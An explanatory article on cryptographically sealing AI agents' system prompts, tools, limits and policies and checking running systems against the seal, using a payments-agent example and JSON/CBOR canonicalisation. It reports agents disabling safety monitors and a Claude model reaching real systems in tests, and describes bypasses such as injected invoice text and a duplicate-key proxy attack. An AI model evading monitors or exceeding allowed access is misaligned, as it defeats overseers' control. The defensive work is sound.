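# Sealing an AI system's governance parameters before it runs, and checking the running system against the seal

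## What it means to seal an AI system's rules

Before an organisation deploys an AI system, it usually sets the system's governance parameters, which determine what the system may do and under whose control. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user's message. It also chooses which tools the system can call, such as a database search or a bank transfer, sets spending limits, and decides at which points a person has to approve. Most of these parameters are text in ordinary files. Anyone with write access can change them in seconds while the system is live, and users will not notice unless the answers become strange.

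Sealing an AI system's rules makes later changes to them detectable. Before the system starts, the organisation puts the governance parameters, or short fingerprints of them, into a file and signs it cryptographically to create a sealed artifact. Anyone can later compare the running system's parameters with the artifact to check whether the approved rules are still in use.

### How approved and running rules come apart

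The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. Over the following hours, Grok answered questions about baseball and the renaming of a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received a reply on the same subject. The answers were so similar that she concluded someone had hard-coded them.

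xAI gave a start time for the change but no end time. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies ceased within a few hours. The company's explanation came late on Thursday 15 May, nearly two days after the edit. It contained three promises: to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change; to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review; and to staff a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems miss.

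In the statement, xAI admitted that it already had a review process for prompt changes and that somebody had circumvented it, so a rule about who may edit the prompt did not stop the edit. Users noticed the change, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI never explained how it had missed the change itself. In February 2025, xAI had blamed an employee for an earlier instruction that censored criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

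Two months after the promises, Grok's rules changed again, this time by mistake. On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI released an update that added deprecated instructions to the bot, which then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update stayed live for 16 hours, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). By then xAI was publishing its prompts on GitHub, but they did not match the rules Grok was running. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the lines xAI blamed, which began "You tell it like it is", appeared nowhere in the published history.

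Most companies do not publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits xAI and Anthropic with publishing theirs, though Anthropic does so only for its Claude apps and not for the interface that developers use. It finds no such transparency for the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Publishing a prompt does not tie the text on the website to the text in the running system.

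The gap can also appear when nobody has changed the prompt. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a Claude model reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but access was available because of what Anthropic, as quoted by Capacity, called a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, only in August because an automated search of its transcripts had missed it. A check of the prompt alone would have passed every time, because the setting that differed was in the network. Only a seal that covered the network configuration, together with a check of the actual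 connection, could have exposed the difference.

### Digests, signatures and the enforcement point

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Some texts must share a digest, since there are more possible texts than the 2^256 possible digests. But nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256, and finding a second text to fit a given digest would take roughly 2^256 attempts, so in practice matching digests mean the texts are identical.

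A digest on its own protects against accidents but hardly against malice, because a person who can edit the prompt can often edit the digest stored beside it. A digital signature closes that hole. The issuer, the person or body that vouches for the rules, holds two mathematically linked keys: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Two operations use them:

- signature = Sign(private key, file)
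- Verify(public key, file, signature) = accept or reject

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature for an altered file that passes a check against the public key. An intruder might instead sign the file with their own key and try to replace the public key with the matching one. The verifier therefore needs a pinned key, which is the issuer's public key, obtained earlier through a separate trusted channel and fixed in place.

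*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes one of the simplest forms of this comparison. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools. At registration, the operator stores a digest of the agent's definition. At the start of each task, a policy engine hashes the running definition again and returns 0 if the two digests agree and 1 if they differ. A legitimate revision counts as a new registration, with a new digest, and retires the old version. The stored digest is the reference value, the digest computed at the start of the task is the measurement, and any difference between them is drift, whatever caused it. This check can finish before the agent takes its first step. Most of the paper's other policies have to apply while the agent works, such as a rule that a person must give approval before a high-risk agent sends anything outside the company.

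Such rules need an enforcement point, a component outside the model that actions must pass through and that can refuse them. Nothing enforces a spending limit that is only written into a prompt, and a cleverly worded document may persuade the model to ignore it. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), a separate program holds a list of permitted tools and argument types, which the operator registered and the agent can never supply. The program rejects any call outside the list in under a millisecond without consulting a language model, and blocks further calls once the agent has used up its quota.

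Some enforcement points apply rules that are not sealed. *Progent* (2025) also checks an agent's tool calls against a policy, but a language model writes that policy from the user's request and the available tools, and may update it during the run. This is reasonable, since nobody can write by hand a policy for every step of every possible task, and in the paper's experiments the initial generated policy defended against many attacks hidden in outside content. But a policy that a model revises during the run has no approved version to serve as a reference value.

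Sealing an AI system's rules makes changes to them detectable but does not prevent them, so "immutable", as designers often call sealed rules, is too strong a word. The file can still be changed, but its bytes will then no longer match the sealed digest. Aegis, for example, is built around an "Immutable Ethics Policy Layer", yet *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) describes amendments as possible "but never silent". Someone must still compare the file with its digest to detect a change, so a signed file that no one checks gives no protection.

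Operators must separately decide what happens when the running system doesn't match the seal. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a strict response for models that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common connection standard. Each request to use a tool travels as a manifest, a small structured file, and the system rejects unsigned, altered or expired manifests before anything runs. An operator who adopts this kind of rule has to be willing to accept interruptions in service. If xAI had applied a similar rule to a sealed prompt, Grok would have stopped responding on the morning of 14 May until someone restored the old prompt or approved the new one.

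Little of this machinery is new. Software publishers have signed their programs since the 1990s so that an operating system can reject an installer altered in transit. Measured boot, which came with the security chips of the 2000s, applied the idea to a computer's start-up. Each stage hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip accumulates the digests in a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite until the machine restarts. The designs for AI agents of 2025 and 2026 borrow from both. Some come from single developers. Attested Intelligence's *AGA MCP Server*, for example, implements the Attested Governance Artifact protocol, a signed policy file with a pinned issuer key. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that a larger body, the Linux Foundation, took on the governance of TRACE in August 2026. TRACE is an open specification for hardware-backed records of what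 an agent ran and under which policies. Unlike the bytes of an ordinary program, however, the bytes of a prompt do not largely determine what the system will do.

### A payments agent

Take a company that lets an AI agent handle its suppliers' invoices. The finance director approves these parameters and signs them:

| Parameter | Approved value |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | read_invoice, propose_payment, send_payment |
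| Limit | 500 euros a payment |
| Human approval | required above 200 euros |
| Policy version | 7 |
| Validity | 90 days |

The agent pays a 140-euro invoice by itself, but a 350-euro invoice needs a person's approval. The enforcement point refuses a 620-euro invoice, regardless of the model's assessment. The version number guards against rollback, in which someone presents an old policy as the current one. The old policy's signature remains valid, so if version 6 allowed 2,000 euros, someone could try to use it to get around the current limit. The expiry date requires the company to review the rules every three months.

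Suppose an engineer raises the limit to 5,000 euros to clear a backlog and forgets to change it back. The agent runs as smoothly as before, so without a seal the company may first learn of the change from its bank statement. If the limit is sealed, the next measurement produces a digest that does not match the sealed one.

### Unchanged, approved, obeyed

When the company tells a supplier or an auditor that its agent "runs under sealed rules", it may be making any of three claims, each of which needs separate evidence: that the parameters are unchanged, that the right person approved them, or that the agent follows them.

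A matching digest supports the first claim only for the bytes that someone measured, at the time they measured them. It does not cover anything the artifact leaves out, which included the internet access in Anthropic's tests. OPAQUE, the company that developed TRACE, argued after another incident that documented policies and sandbox settings do not by themselves prove which controls stayed in force. OPAQUE sells technology for producing that proof, but the Anthropic case supports its argument.

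The signature is the evidence of approval, but it proves less than people tend to assume. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) states that a signature certifies that the sender of a message knew a certain key. If the finance director's private key is stored on a shared server, an assistant or a thief can sign a version 8 that verifies just as well as version 7 did. A valid signature also doesn't show that the director read what she signed.

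A matching digest and a valid signature don't show that a system will obey its rules. There are good grounds for confidence that the 500-euro limit will hold, provided every payment passes through the enforcement point. There is less reason for confidence in rules written in prose. xAI blamed Grok's behaviour in July 2025 on several lines in its prompt, including an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. That instruction looks harmless, and xAI had to run repeated experiments on the prompt to establish that lines like it were leading the bot to echo extremist posts. If a reviewer had approved and sealed those lines, the digest would have matched and the signature would have verified, but Grok would have posted the same replies.

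*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* proposes to address this third claim by stating the policy in formal logic and requiring a checkable proof of compliance before each action. That looks feasible for a rule like "at most 500 euros" but much less so for "be truthful". Even perfect compliance would not make the rules good. For example, a fraudster could send the payments agent three false invoices for 190 euros each without violating any parameter in the table.

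### Who might defeat the seal

If an outsider breaks into the company's server and edits the policy file, a check against the seal will reveal the change because the outsider cannot sign the new version. But many attacks on agents never touch the parameters. For example, an invoice can contain hidden text instructing the model to pay a different account, and every digest will still match. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) uses signatures and chained hashes against compromised components and network attacks, and policy checks at the moment of action against injected content and gradual attacks.

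The careless operator has legitimate access and no bad intent, like the engineer with the backlog or the xAI staff who shipped the July update. Sealing may give the most protection for the effort here, because a careless person doesn't try to defeat the check. The May edit to Grok was different because it went around a review. But the seal constrains an employee without the private key just as it would an outsider.

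A dishonest operator is much harder to deal with. It owns the machine, the private key and the comparison program, so it can sign whatever it likes, show one policy and run another, or report a match that never took place. Golbeck had this worry about Grok. She thought it was "awfully easy for the people who are in charge of these algorithms" to manipulate what users read. A seal that such an operator both makes and checks proves nothing to anyone else, so outsiders need some of the evidence to be outside the operator's control. Attestation, a hardware-signed record of what the hardware has loaded, could provide this. TRACE builds on processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that even the cloud provider's administrators cannot read it.

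The remaining adversary is the AI system itself, even if it has nothing like a motive. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened monitoring tools during internal coding jobs, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. An agent with that access could just as easily rewrite its own limits. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* guards against this by having the operator register the intended document's digest before the agent starts or reads any outside source, using a tool that is not on the agent's tool list. Similarly, for the payments agent, the program that compares each amount with 500 euros would run under an account the agent cannot reach, and the private key would be kept off that machine.

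## Choosing which parameters to seal

None of the five rows in the finance director's table for the payments agent covers the system prompt, the model, the code behind send_payment or the servers that the agent can reach. A change to any of these could send money to the wrong account while all five rows stayed as she signed them. A digest reveals changes only in the data that went into it, so the organisation has to decide what to seal before it computes the digest.

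Agent Manifest, a 2026 specification for a single signed file covering ten parts of an AI agent, offers a convenient checklist. OPAQUE (2026) released it as open source on 23 June, and Imran Siddique, who had created a toolkit for governing agents while at Microsoft, led the work. The specification is separate from TRACE, which also came from OPAQUE. *Agent Manifest SDK*, the page for the accompanying software, gives the specification's version as 0.1, and the software is an alpha release. In July OPAQUE expected to contribute the specification "in the coming months" to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts open-source agent projects under the Linux Foundation, but the foundation's *Projects* page does not list it. Details may well change, so for now the ten items are more useful as a list of things to consider than as a standard to comply with.

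### Going through the candidates

The first parameter to seal is the system prompt, and its digest fixes the exact wording. Many prompts are templates, in which software fills in the date or the user's name. Hashing the finished text causes a false alarm whenever the date changes, while the template's hash doesn't cover the values that fill the blanks. Sealing the template together with a list of the values allowed in each blank is usually better.

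Policy rules are the second item. In Agent Manifest they are files in Cedar or Rego, two languages for writing access rules, or in YAML, a plain format for settings. Besides their digest, the manifest holds a version number and an enforcement mode, which the project's example sets to "enforce". Including the mode is wise because if an engineer could turn enforcement off without changing the digest, the sealed rules would stay in place but have no effect.

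For tools, the manifest covers every description and every schema (the format of a tool's inputs and outputs). A language model selects tools based on their descriptions, so an added sentence such as "always call this tool before making a payment" can redirect an agent without any change to the code. The digest of a description does not cover the tool's code, which falls partly under another item, the supply chain. That item includes the digest of the container (the packaged program with its libraries), records of how the software was built and from which components, and similar information about the MCP servers that supply tools.

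The manifest identifies the model by a digest of the model file if the organisation runs the model itself, and by a version label if it rents access from a provider. For the retrieval corpus, the collection of documents an agent searches before it answers, the manifest holds a Merkle root. To compute the root, software hashes each document, then hashes the digests together in pairs until one is left. Any change to the collection, even one added page, changes the root, but the root doesn't show that the documents are accurate. For memory, the notes an agent keeps between tasks, the manifest holds an approved baseline with a time limit, after which somebody has to approve the memory again.

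When agents create or instruct other agents, the manifest records the delegation as a signed chain from a responsible person to the current agent. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) specifies limits for such a chain in each agent's certificate, a signed file that identifies the agent. The certificate sets the most sensitive credentials the agent may use, the models it may run, its maximum request rate and its depth, which is how many further levels of agents it may create. A sub-agent's limits can never exceed its parent's, and its depth must be strictly smaller. An agent with a depth of two can therefore create one with a depth of one, and an agent with a depth of zero can't create any.

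The last two items, the decision trace and the human approvals, are records made while the agent works, so a file signed before start-up can't contain them. At most, the file can fix where the record begins and which key signs it. An organisation can also seal in advance the rules on which actions need approval and who may give it.

The manifest includes an expiry field, set to 90 days in the project's example. Expiry works only if nobody can turn back the clock on the machine that does the checking.

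That same example fills in only the prompt, the policy and the model, three of the ten items. If someone later gave the agent a new tool, a manifest built this way would still pass verification, unless the policy file listed the permitted tools. Readers therefore learn little from a valid manifest until they know which items it covers.

### Capabilities and conversation

A list of ten equally ranked items doesn't help an organisation choose which to seal when some of them change every minute. Zhou offers a principle for choosing. A language model receives tool definitions and user messages in the same form, as sequences of tokens (word fragments), but the software around the model can tell them apart. Tool definitions rarely change and determine which actions are possible, while the conversation changes with every message and determines which of those actions the agent chooses. Zhou calls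 this the capability-context separation. Under it, the organisation seals the model's identity, the tools and the permissions, and reauthorises them whenever they change. It doesn't seal the conversation, but keeps records of it that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Ignoring the difference allows an attack that Zhou calls silent capability escalation. Suppose an organisation certifies an agent to use a code generator and a test runner, and the agent later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. An ordinary certificate identifies the agent and its key but not its tools, so it stays valid, and services keep accepting the agent even though it can now reach the open internet. Hashing the agent's program doesn't detect the change, because the program stays the same when the agent discovers a new tool through MCP. Zhou makes this objection to BAID, an earlier system that ties an agent's identity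 to its program code.

Zhou's answer is the skills manifest hash. For each tool, the issuer writes down an identifier (sid), a version (ver), a digest of the tool (h) and its permissions (P). It then puts the whole list into canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it as bytes, and hashes it:

H_cert = SHA-256(canonical({(sid_1, ver_1, h_1, P_1), …, (sid_n, ver_n, h_n, P_n)}))

The certificate contains this value. When the agent asks for access at time t, the verifier computes the same function over the tools the agent has at that moment, and grants access only if H(t) = H_cert. In the example, the browser adds a third entry to the list, which changes the digest, so the agent loses its access until someone approves the longer list. The same test detects when an attacker replaces a tool's code but keeps its name and version number, as long as h is a digest of the code.

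Zhou treats memory as conversation, so changing it doesn't change H(t), while Agent Manifest seals an approved baseline of it. Zhou's certificate also has no field for the system prompt, so the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt would not have invalidated the certificate. Separating sealed parameters from conversation works well for an agent's powers but less well for its instructions. Suppose the payments agent's memory contains the note "the director has approved this supplier's new account". The model may well treat that note like a line of its prompt, since both reach it as tokens. The possible harm depends on which decisions the enforcement point leaves to the model. If the model doesn't control the payment limit, a false note can't get a 620-euro payment past it, but it can divert a 140-euro payment to the wrong account.

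### What a digest cannot pin down

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can hash the weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine how the model responds. A customer who uses a hosted model over the internet can't, because the customer has no access to the weights. The example manifest instead identifies the model by a label made up of the provider's name, a model name and a version string, "20251001". Sealing the label is still worthwhile because it exposes changes on the customer's side, such as an engineer switching to a cheaper model. But if the provider alters the weights or adds its own instructions without changing the label, the comparison will still succeed.

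Closed-source tools pose the same problem. Zhou takes h from the source code of an open-source tool, but for a closed one h covers only the public description: name, version and request format. Zhou concedes that the supplier could change the code without changing the description. The skills manifest hash therefore can't detect replaced code in the tools that the customer can't inspect. Zhou's additional safeguard is to rerun recorded requests and compare the answers, which can reveal a change in behaviour but not its cause.

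Memory is difficult for a different reason. The organisation can hash all of it, but the agent writes to it as part of its job, so a strict comparison with the baseline would fail after the first new note. One way around this is to keep two stores, an approved one that the agent can only read and another for new notes, which someone reviews before they move into the approved store. If new notes can wait 30 days for review, a false note that an attacker plants on the first day can influence the agent for a month, and the reviewer has to recognise it among all the harmless ones.

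### Rules that a program can apply

An organisation can seal any text, including rules that a program can't apply. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of a prompt instruction to "never send emails containing customer data without approval". The instruction makes unapproved emails of this kind less likely, but sealing it doesn't make the model obey.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a format for rules that software can apply. A Policy Card is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Each rule names who acts, the action, its object, a condition and an effect. The effect must be "allow", "deny" or "require_escalation", which passes the decision to a person. A validator rejects any card that lacks a required section or contains an unknown effect.

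One of Mavračić's examples is a bank's payments assistant. The assistant may make a payment of up to 2,000 if the customer has passed the identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is trusted enough, nothing matches a sanctions list and the recipient is not new. The decision goes to a person if the risk score is 0.70 or higher, if a new recipient would get 1,000 or more, or if one of a few other triggers applies. The payment is refused if the customer fails the identity check or something matches a sanctions list.

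Because the rules are explicit, a reviewer can look for gaps before signing. A payment of 3,000 to a familiar recipient with a low risk score fits none of the three rules that Mavračić prints, and neither does a payment of 500 to a new one. The full card may close these gaps, but any enforcement point needs a default for cases that no rule covers and an order of precedence for cases that fit two, such as a high-risk payment by a customer who also failed the identity check. Both should be sealed, because otherwise an engineer could turn refusals into payments without changing any rule.

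The conditions also depend on outside values. The card fixes the threshold of 0.70 but not the program that calculates the risk score, and a new version of that program might give 0.65 to a payment that used to get 0.75. If the bank controls the program, it can seal that too. But the sanctions list has to change whenever the authorities update it, so the bank would do better to seal the source of the list and record which edition it used for each decision.

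Some rules look mechanical, but a gateway can't fully enforce them. Mavračić's card for a medical triage assistant always denies the action "issue_diagnosis". A gateway can refuse a request with that name, but the assistant might write "this sounds like appendicitis" in an ordinary reply without making the request. Rules about single actions also miss harmful combinations. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that an agent with permission to read a database and permission to send email can leak data. Preventing this takes a rule that refers to earlier steps, such as one that blocks outside email once the agent has opened customer records.

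Before deployment, the organisation stores the card's version and hash in a registry, and any change requires a new version and fresh approval. Mavračić leaves cryptographic attestations to later extensions, so a card still needs an issuer's signature to become a sealed artifact. Mavračić also envisages agents that read and enforce their own cards. Such an agent has the same weakness as any prompt, because the model that might break the rule is also the one applying it. The paper's other option, a policy gateway between the agent and its tools, is safer.

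### Too little and too much

If an organisation seals too few parameters, an agent can gain power by a route that no digest covers. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, that route was the network connection. Tools that run code are another. Zhou calls these tools unbounded because the manifest correctly records that the agent can execute code but doesn't indicate what the code will do. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes an agent that bypasses the approved email tool by writing its own function for sending email. The list of tools, and therefore its digest, stays the same. An organisation can confine a code-running tool to a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, but then it needs to seal the sandbox's settings too.

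It helps to start from the harm and work backwards to the settings that allow it. For the payments agent, the company would list every way money can leave its bank account, then identify which setting allows each one. If the agent can read a file that contains the bank password, it may be able to move money without send_payment, and the 500-euro limit then covers only one of the two ways out of the account.

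Sealing too much causes problems that grow more slowly and are easier to overlook. Suppose a customer-service agent searches a set of help pages that staff edit forty times a day. If the seal covers the pages' Merkle root, the check reports forty differences a day, all legitimate. People soon learn to dismiss such alarms, including any raised by an unauthorized change.

Re-signing causes a similar problem. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. Each takes under 100 microseconds, so Zhou calls this negligible, and the computing time is indeed only about a twentieth of a second a year. But Zhou also requires a person or organisation to reauthorise every change explicitly, and at ten minutes a review, 520 reviews take about 87 hours. To reduce the load, Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and wildcards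 such as web_search@^2.0, which accepts every release from 2.0 up to 3.0. Both save work by skipping the review, and the wildcard would accept a malicious release numbered 2.1. Updating all ten tools on the same day each week is a better way to reduce the work. One digest covers the whole list, so the issuer signs 52 times a year and someone still looks at each change, though urgent security fixes will sometimes break the schedule.

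An item usually belongs under the seal if changing it could let the agent do something the approver didn't agree to, and if it changes slowly enough for the approver to review every change. If an item matters but changes too fast for that, the organisation can seal the rule about who may change it and record each change. An item that gives the agent no new power and hardly affects its decisions can be left unsealed.

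### Sorting the payments agent's parameters

Assume the company rents its model from a provider and wrote the three tools itself. It also keeps a list of suppliers' bank accounts, which the accounts department updates most weeks.

| Item | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 500 euros, approval above 200 euros, refusal if no rule applies | Sealed | The enforcement point can apply these rules exactly, and any change affects money |
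| Descriptions, code and permissions of the three tools | Sealed | A fourth tool or altered code would give the agent new powers |
| Network access, restricted to the bank, the invoice store and the model provider | Sealed | It closes routes around send_payment |
| System prompt template | Sealed | It rarely changes and influences every decision, although nothing enforces it |
| Model version label | Sealed | It exposes a switch of model inside the company |
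| Memory between invoices, switched off | Sealed | Each invoice stands alone, so there is no need for a baseline |
| Creation of other agents, switched off | Sealed | The task doesn't need it |
| Who may approve payments and edit the supplier list | Sealed | These roles change rarely and control everything that stays flexible |
| Policy version and 90-day validity | Sealed | They guard against rollback and forgotten rules |
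| Supplier accounts | Recorded | The list changes too often for the director to sign each edition |
| Invoices, proposed payments, approvals and refusals | Recorded | They don't exist until the agent is running |
| Model weights | Left out | The provider doesn't disclose them |
| Wording of the notices sent to suppliers after payment | Left out | It has no effect on what the agent can pay |

The list of supplier accounts is the hardest item to classify. It is an obvious target for fraud, and people may notice the record of a false account only after the money has gone. To deal with this, the company can seal another rule that requires a person to approve every payment to an account, whatever the amount, for 14 days after someone adds or changes it. The accounts department can then update the list without a new signature from the director, and the agent has no tool for editing it.

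## Turning the parameters into one digest

The finance director now has a list of parameters to seal, but a hash function takes bytes, and the same list can become bytes in many ways. The payments agent's five original parameters are enough to show the problem. An engineer might type them like this in JSON:

```
{
  "version": 7,
  "limit_eur": 500,
  "approval_above_eur": 200,
  "tools": ["read_invoice", "propose_payment", "send_payment"],
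  "valid_days": 90
}
```

A program that loads these settings and saves them again might write this:

```
{"tools":["read_invoice","propose_payment","send\u005fpayment"],
"valid_days":90,"approval_above_eur":200.00,"limit_eur":5e2,"version":7.0}
```

Here 5e2 is another way to write 500, and \u005f another way to write an underscore. Both files contain the same policy, but their bytes differ, so SHA-256 gives two unrelated digests. If the company sealed the first file and a verifier hashed the second, the check would report drift even though nobody had changed a rule.

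A canonical form removes the choice of spelling. Issuer and verifier each parse the data, write it out again under one fixed set of rules and hash the result. Under the most common rules for JSON, both files become this single line:

```
{"approval_above_eur":200,"limit_eur":500,"tools":["read_invoice","propose_payment","send_payment"],"valid_days":90,"version":7}
```

If A and B are the two files and canon is the rewriting step, then SHA-256(A) ≠ SHA-256(B), but SHA-256(canon(A)) = SHA-256(canon(B)).

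The company could avoid this work by keeping the original file and hashing its exact bytes. Lundblade (2026) writes in *CBOR Serialization and Determinism* that a protocol needs a deterministic encoding when each party builds the data for itself, rather than receiving the exact bytes that the other party hashed. The simple method suits the system prompt template, which is one text file. It works less well for the limits, which may be in a database or in the enforcement point's memory in the running agent. The verifier would then have to rebuild the file from those values before hashing it.

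### The rules for JSON

The rules used above come from *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published as RFC 8785, in which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman define one output for any acceptable JSON data. It is an informational document, not an official internet standard, but designers of AI agent records have largely settled on it. According to *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the mature efforts in this field independently arrived at an RFC 8785 digest plus a signature.

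The output has no whitespace between its elements and is encoded in UTF-8, the usual way of turning characters into bytes. The keys (the field names) are sorted, including those in nested objects. Arrays keep their order because it can matter in JSON. The order of the three tools in the payments policy doesn't matter, but the digest would change if a database returned them in a different order. The company therefore needs its own rule in addition to the RFC's, such as listing tools alphabetically before canonicalising.

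Numbers follow JavaScript's conventions, so 4.50 becomes 4.5, 2e-3 becomes 0.002 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. JavaScript stores every ordinary number in 64 bits, which can represent every whole number exactly only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991. Beyond that, neighbouring numbers such as 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 can be stored as the same value and so produce the same canonical bytes. If the company sealed a supplier's 16-digit account number as a JSON number, changing the last digit might not change the digest. Rundgren and colleagues require such values to be written as strings, and they advise against floating-point numbers for money because decimal fractions can cause rounding errors. The payments policy could count whole cents, writing 50000 instead of 500.00, and stay well below the limit.

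In strings, most characters appear as themselves, so the escaped underscore turns back into a plain one. Quotation marks, backslashes and control characters stay escaped, each in one permitted form. Dates need care because JSON has no date type. Some parsers convert a string such as "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" into a date object and later write it back as "2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z", which changes the digest even though the moment is the same. Rundgren and colleagues therefore tell implementers to leave such strings unconverted until after canonicalisation.

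The RFC also does not resolve an ambiguity in Unicode, where "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a combining accent. The two look identical on screen but give different digests. Attestix's *Bundle wire format*, a vendor's format for evidence files, converts such text to a single form. This is sensible, but the company acknowledges that the output is then no longer strict RFC 8785. Attestix also starts from Python's standard JSON writer, which writes 7.0 where the RFC requires 7. A verifier who assumed that "JCS-style" meant JCS could get a mismatch on an unaltered file, so the artifact should name its exact method. IETF's *Vaara Receipt* (2026), an individual's draft, does this with the label "jcs-rfc8785" and puts "sha256:" in front of each digest.

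Implementers can test their software against published examples. The RFC includes a small object with awkward numbers and characters, its canonical text, and the resulting bytes in hexadecimal. A program whose output differs by even one byte isn't following the rules, but a match doesn't prove that it handles every other input correctly.

A canonical form encodes equal data as the same bytes, but what counts as equal depends on the software. The number 500 and the string "500" still produce different bytes, as do "EUR" and "euro". The company therefore still has to fix field names, types and units in a schema, and seal the schema along with the values.

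### The binary alternative

CBOR is a binary format with roughly the same building blocks as JSON, and it is popular on small devices. Like JSON, it allows several encodings of the same value. The array [1, 2] can begin with its length, giving the bytes 82 01 02, or end with a stop byte, giving 9f 01 02 ff. The number zero can be encoded as 00, 18 00 or 19 00 00.

*CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (Bormann, 2025) gives each item only one encoding by requiring three things: the shortest form that preserves the value, lengths stated at the start, and keys sorted by their encoded bytes. The scheme is easier to implement than JavaScript's number formatting, which is so complex that the JSON specification doesn't reproduce the algorithm.

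The formats also differ in which values they treat as the same. RFC 8785 encodes both 1 and 1.0 as 1, while Bormann's scheme encodes the integer as 01 and the floating-point number as f93c00. If the issuer's program stored the payment limit as an integer and the verifier's read it as a floating-point number, the JSON digests would match but the CBOR digests wouldn't. Separating the types exposes changes of type, which can matter to software, but it causes false alarms if the company hasn't specified the type of each field. IETF's *CBOR::Core* (2025), another draft, also separates the types and treats 0, 0.0 and -0.0 as three distinct values.

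The label "deterministic CBOR" isn't precise enough, because the CBOR standard defines two key orders, according to the documentation of *cbor2*, a programming library. The recommended order compares the encoded keys byte by byte, while the older one puts shorter encodings first. The key 100 is encoded as 18 64 and the key -1 as 20, so 100 comes first in the recommended order and second in the older one. Bormann's document and Lundblade's are both drafts, so an artifact that has to remain checkable for years should record which version it used.

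JSON is the better choice for the payments agent, mainly because the finance director and an auditor can open the file and read the limit. CBOR makes more sense if the enforcement point runs on a small device or the rest of the system already uses CBOR.

### One file, two verdicts

Programs that use the same canonical form can still disagree about a particular file. Attested Intelligence, the company behind the Attested Governance Artifact format, has documented several such cases. It publishes verifiers in JavaScript, Go and Python for its evidence bundles, which are files of signed records of what an agent was allowed or forbidden to do. Six verifier configurations gave the same verdict on 54 test cases, and the five that read files directly also agreed on seven more.

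One test case wrote a record's position number as 0.0 instead of 0. Before passing the data to the verifiers, the test program read it and wrote it out again, which turned 0.0 into 0 and removed the difference the case was supposed to test. When the company ran the verifiers on the original file, the Python package aga-governance rejected it and the others accepted it. The same thing happened with 1.0.

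Attested Intelligence's verifiers also disagreed about how to sort some unusual keys. Rundgren and colleagues sort keys by their UTF-16 code units, the 16-bit pieces in which JavaScript stores text. Most characters fit in one piece, but emoji and some rare scripts take two. The RFC's test data contains a grinning-face emoji, whose first piece is D83D, and a Hebrew letter stored as FB33. The emoji comes first because D83D is the smaller number. A program that compares whole characters puts the Hebrew letter first, because the emoji's full number is 1F600. The JavaScript verifiers used the RFC's order and the Go and Python verifiers didn't, so a bundle with such keys passed in one language and failed in the others.

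Both disagreements are inconvenient rather than dangerous, because the stricter program rejects a genuine file and no program accepts a forged one. The company says none of the software it ships produces such keys. Still, a supplier and an auditor with different verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same file. The simplest precaution is to use only plain English letters, digits and underscores in a policy file's keys, because all the sorting methods put these in the same order.

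Repeated keys are more dangerous because JSON parsers commonly accept them, and some keep the first value while others keep the last. In the company's tests, someone could insert a forged "decision": "PERMITTED" ahead of the signed "decision": "DENIED". The verifiers read the last value, which was genuine, and reported the bundle as verified. A person scrolling through the file, or a tool that kept the first value, would read the forged "PERMITTED" instead.

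The same ambiguity could get a forbidden action past the enforcement point. Version 3.6.2 of the company's proxy, which checks tool calls before forwarding them, read the last copy of a repeated "method" field. An attacker could put a tool call first and a harmless method last. The proxy checked only the harmless method and, when the tool server was connected over HTTP, forwarded the message unchanged. A server that kept the first copy then ran the tool call, even if the policy denied it, and the records contained no decision about it. The attack failed over the default connection because the proxy rewrote each message with only one method before sending it. Attested Intelligence made the proxy reject repeated field names in version 3.6.5.

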